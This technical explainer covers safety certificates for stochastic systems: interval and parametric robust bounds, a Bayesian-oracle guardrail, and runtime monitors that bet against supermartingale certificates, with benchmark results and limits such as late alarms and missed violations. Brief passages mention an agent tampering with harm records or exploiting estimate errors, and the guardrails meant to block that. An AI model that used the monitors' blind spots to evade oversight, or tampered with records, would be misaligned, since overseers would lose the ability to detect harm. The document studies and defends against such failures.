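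Take the machine with the states Running, Fault, Stopped and Harm, and suppose that the real distributions in Running and Fault may differ from the model's by 0.001 in total variation. The worst case moves 0.001 of probability from Stopped to Harm in both states. The equations for the most dangerous policy become

$$x_R=0.1\,x_F+0.001,\qquad x_F=0.8\,x_R+0.051,$$

and the harm probability from Running rises from 0.00543 to 0.00663, with no time limit. The increase is 0.001 times 1.2, the average number of steps the machine spends in these two states. The general allowance $T\eta$ would exceed 1 after 1,000 steps because it also counts the steps after the machine has stopped.

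The set has to include transitions that the original model lacks. Here, the worst case includes a direct move from Running to Harm, which had probability zero in that model. If engineers put intervals only around the transitions they had listed, the bound would not cover an event they had overlooked.

Interval models also allow the transition probabilities in every state to take their worst values at the same time. When one physical cause, such as wear, affects many transitions, a model with a shared parameter is more accurate. Mallik and Žikelić note that parametric models are strictly more expressive than interval models, because suitable parameters can also represent intervals. Their certificates $V(x,u)$ hold for every value of the parameter $u$ in a region. They also help when the true value is unknown, because the proof only needs the function to be valid for that value. The policy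 must not depend on an unknown $u$, but one version of the certificate covers all policies, including those that ignore $u$.

This extra generality takes computing time. On three versions of a random walk with one state variable, the faster of two solvers took between 83 and 144 seconds to classify all but 15% of the parameter values as provably good or provably bad. For one version, both solvers exceeded the 15-minute limit when the undecided part had to be reduced to 12.5%.

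Sometimes one fixed function works for a whole range. For $dX=-X\,dt+s\,dW$ with harm at $|X|\ge3$, the exponential barrier $V=e^{a(x^2-9)}$ with $a=1/0.18$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}V=\big(as^2-2a(1-as^2)\,x^2\big)\,V .$$

The right-hand side grows with $s$ at every $x$, so a growth limit that holds for $s=0.35$ also holds for all weaker noise. Covering every $s$ up to 0.35 instead of only $s=0.3$ raises the harm bound at $T=100$ from $1.0\times10^{-20}$ to $1.3\times10^{-20}$. The bound still holds if $s$ varies within this range during the run, because $V$ does not depend on $s$. At $s=0.43$ this certificate proves nothing, although harm would still be extremely unlikely. A smaller $a$ would cover stronger noise but give a weaker bound.

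### A bound over plausible theories

Engineers still have to choose the set of models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to choose it. The method starts with a finite or countable list of theories, each of which has a prior probability and predicts the observations and the probability of harm. Bayes' rule turns each prior into a posterior as data arrive. The main assumption is that one theory on the list is exactly true and has a positive prior.

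If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the theories are all distinct, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does, but they do not specify how much data is enough.

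An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, they use the fact that one divided by the posterior of the true theory is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
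2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the largest harm probability that any remaining theory predicts.

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the result is a valid upper bound for every action.

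With 1,000 equally likely theories and $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-5}$, so a theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 can be enough to block an action. Such theories can take a long time to drop out. If two theories start with equal probability and differ only in that the second includes a harmful event with probability $10^{-7}$ per step, it takes about 115 million steps without the event for the second theory's posterior to fall below $10^{-5}$. The Bayesian method therefore needs at least as much data about rare events as direct testing does. Because $\delta$ is itself an allowance for error, a total limit of one in a million requires a $\delta$ below one in a million and an even smaller $\alpha$.

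Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten possible actions. The average reward of each action depends on a hidden list of ten bits, which gives 1,024 theories. A reward above a threshold makes the game explode, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each guardrail. With small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the harm probability over all theories. The guarantee is informative only when $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, so it does not cover the settings in which the agent could earn much reward.

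The assumption that one of the listed theories is exactly true is hard to meet outside a game. If none is and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, and these may underestimate the probability of a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues also list practical problems: computing the posteriors, finding the most cautious plausible theory in time, and preventing an agent from exploiting errors in the estimate.

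As long as the recording of harm works, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records harm make the same predictions, so data from that period cannot distinguish them. If $\alpha$ is small, the list keeps both theories with high probability. A guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the record, provided that the theory of when harm occurs counts tampering as harm.

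### Betting against a certificate

One can test during operation whether $V$ behaves as the proof requires, without checking whether the whole model is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the first general method for this, which needs only the certificate and one stream of observed states.

A single increase in $V$ proves nothing, since the certificate only limits the average change. The monitor therefore collects evidence by placing imaginary bets that $V$ will grow faster than allowed. Let $c$ be the permitted growth per step. After each step, the monitor computes a score

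$$W_n=\frac{V(X_{n+1})-V(X_n)-c}{B_n},$$

where $B_n$ is a bound, known before the step, on how far the numerator can fall below zero. The score is therefore never below −1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a stake $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1 from past observations, and multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda_nW_n$.

If the certificate's condition holds in the real environment, the expected score is at most zero, so the wealth cannot grow on average, whatever the stakes. The wealth is then a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm over the system's entire life is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks the data. If the condition holds at first and fails later, the probability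 of an alarm before the first failure is still at most 5%.

In the main example, a robot starts at distance 10 from its target and should get within distance 1. Each step moves it 0.01 forwards or, with probability 1/4, 0.01 backwards. The certificate is the distance, which must fall by 0.005 per step on average. With $B_n=0.02$, a backward step scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. At a stake of 0.2, a backward step multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.95, so the average multiplier is exactly 1.

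The real environment contains a hill between distances 7 and 3 that the model leaves out. In the steepest version tested, the robot slips half the time at the steepest point. If it slipped that often at every step, a stake of 0.2 would raise the monitor's wealth from 1 to 20 in about 70 steps. Over the actual slope, the median delay was about 440 to 670 observations, depending on the monitor's rule for setting stakes. Without the hill, the robot would cross the whole stretch in about 800 steps.

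These delays depend on the loss bound $B_n$. The value 0.02 assumes that the robot never moves more than 0.01 in one step. If the only constraint were that the distance cannot become negative, $B_n$ would be 5 at the steepest point, and the wealth would take about 3,000 steps to reach 20 even with the largest stake. If the robot can move more than 0.01 in one step in the real environment, the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

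### Detection in the benchmarks

Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the next score to set the stake: from all stored scores equally, mainly from recent scores, or mainly from scores in nearby states. Each monitor also keeps part of its capital in reserve and opens new accounts every 256 observations, because an old account may have lost most of its wealth before a violation begins. The table gives the number of detections in 50 runs of at most 32,768 observations each. The median delay is in brackets where at least half the runs led to an alarm.

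| System and change | Observations in violation | All scores | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, random inflow in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, random inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
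| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the run, so a monitor that pools all scores misses the failures. Weighting nearby states lets the monitor bet only where the condition fails. No method was best in every test. In another test, which had a temporary fault, only monitors that favoured recent scores raised an alarm in more than half the runs.

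The researchers also used 16 neural certificates from Badings and colleagues. With changed dynamics, the monitor based on nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other two monitors did so in about 11%. The researchers had slowed the systems' steady motion by a factor of 20 to make the runs longer. At the original speed, many runs would probably end before a monitor had enough evidence. Nobody verified that the certificates hold for the slowed systems, so these alarms show little about the monitors' accuracy.

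### Late alarms and silence

The monitor raises an alarm only after evidence has accumulated. With $\delta=0.05$ and all the capital in one account, a suitable constant stake gives a 95% chance of an alarm within about $48/\varepsilon^2$ observations if the expected score is at least $\varepsilon$ at every step and no score exceeds 1. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 480,000 observations, or about 13 hours at ten per second. By this formula, a violation half as large takes four times as long to detect, so it adds twice as much to the harm bound before the alarm.

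The monitor gives no warning of sudden harm. If a relay sticks once in ten million steps and causes harm immediately, $V$ behaves normally until it jumps to 1. Monitoring helps against changes that show up in ordinary operation, such as a weaker heater or a steeper slope.

A monitor may raise no alarm even when the model is wrong. The controller that was 5% weaker violated its condition at every observation, but each monitor missed this in more than half the runs. Monitors also test the condition only in states that the system visits, so they provide no evidence about dangerous regions it has not entered.

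An alarm does not mean that harm is near. On the gentler hills, the robot still moves towards its target on average, only more slowly than the certificate requires. The natural response to an alarm is to switch to a backup controller, but if the backup's proof uses the same model, the alarm casts doubt on that proof too. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to future work. A backup is suitable if its certificate covers a wider set of models, for example a heating controller whose proof still holds when the heater has lost a fifth of its power.
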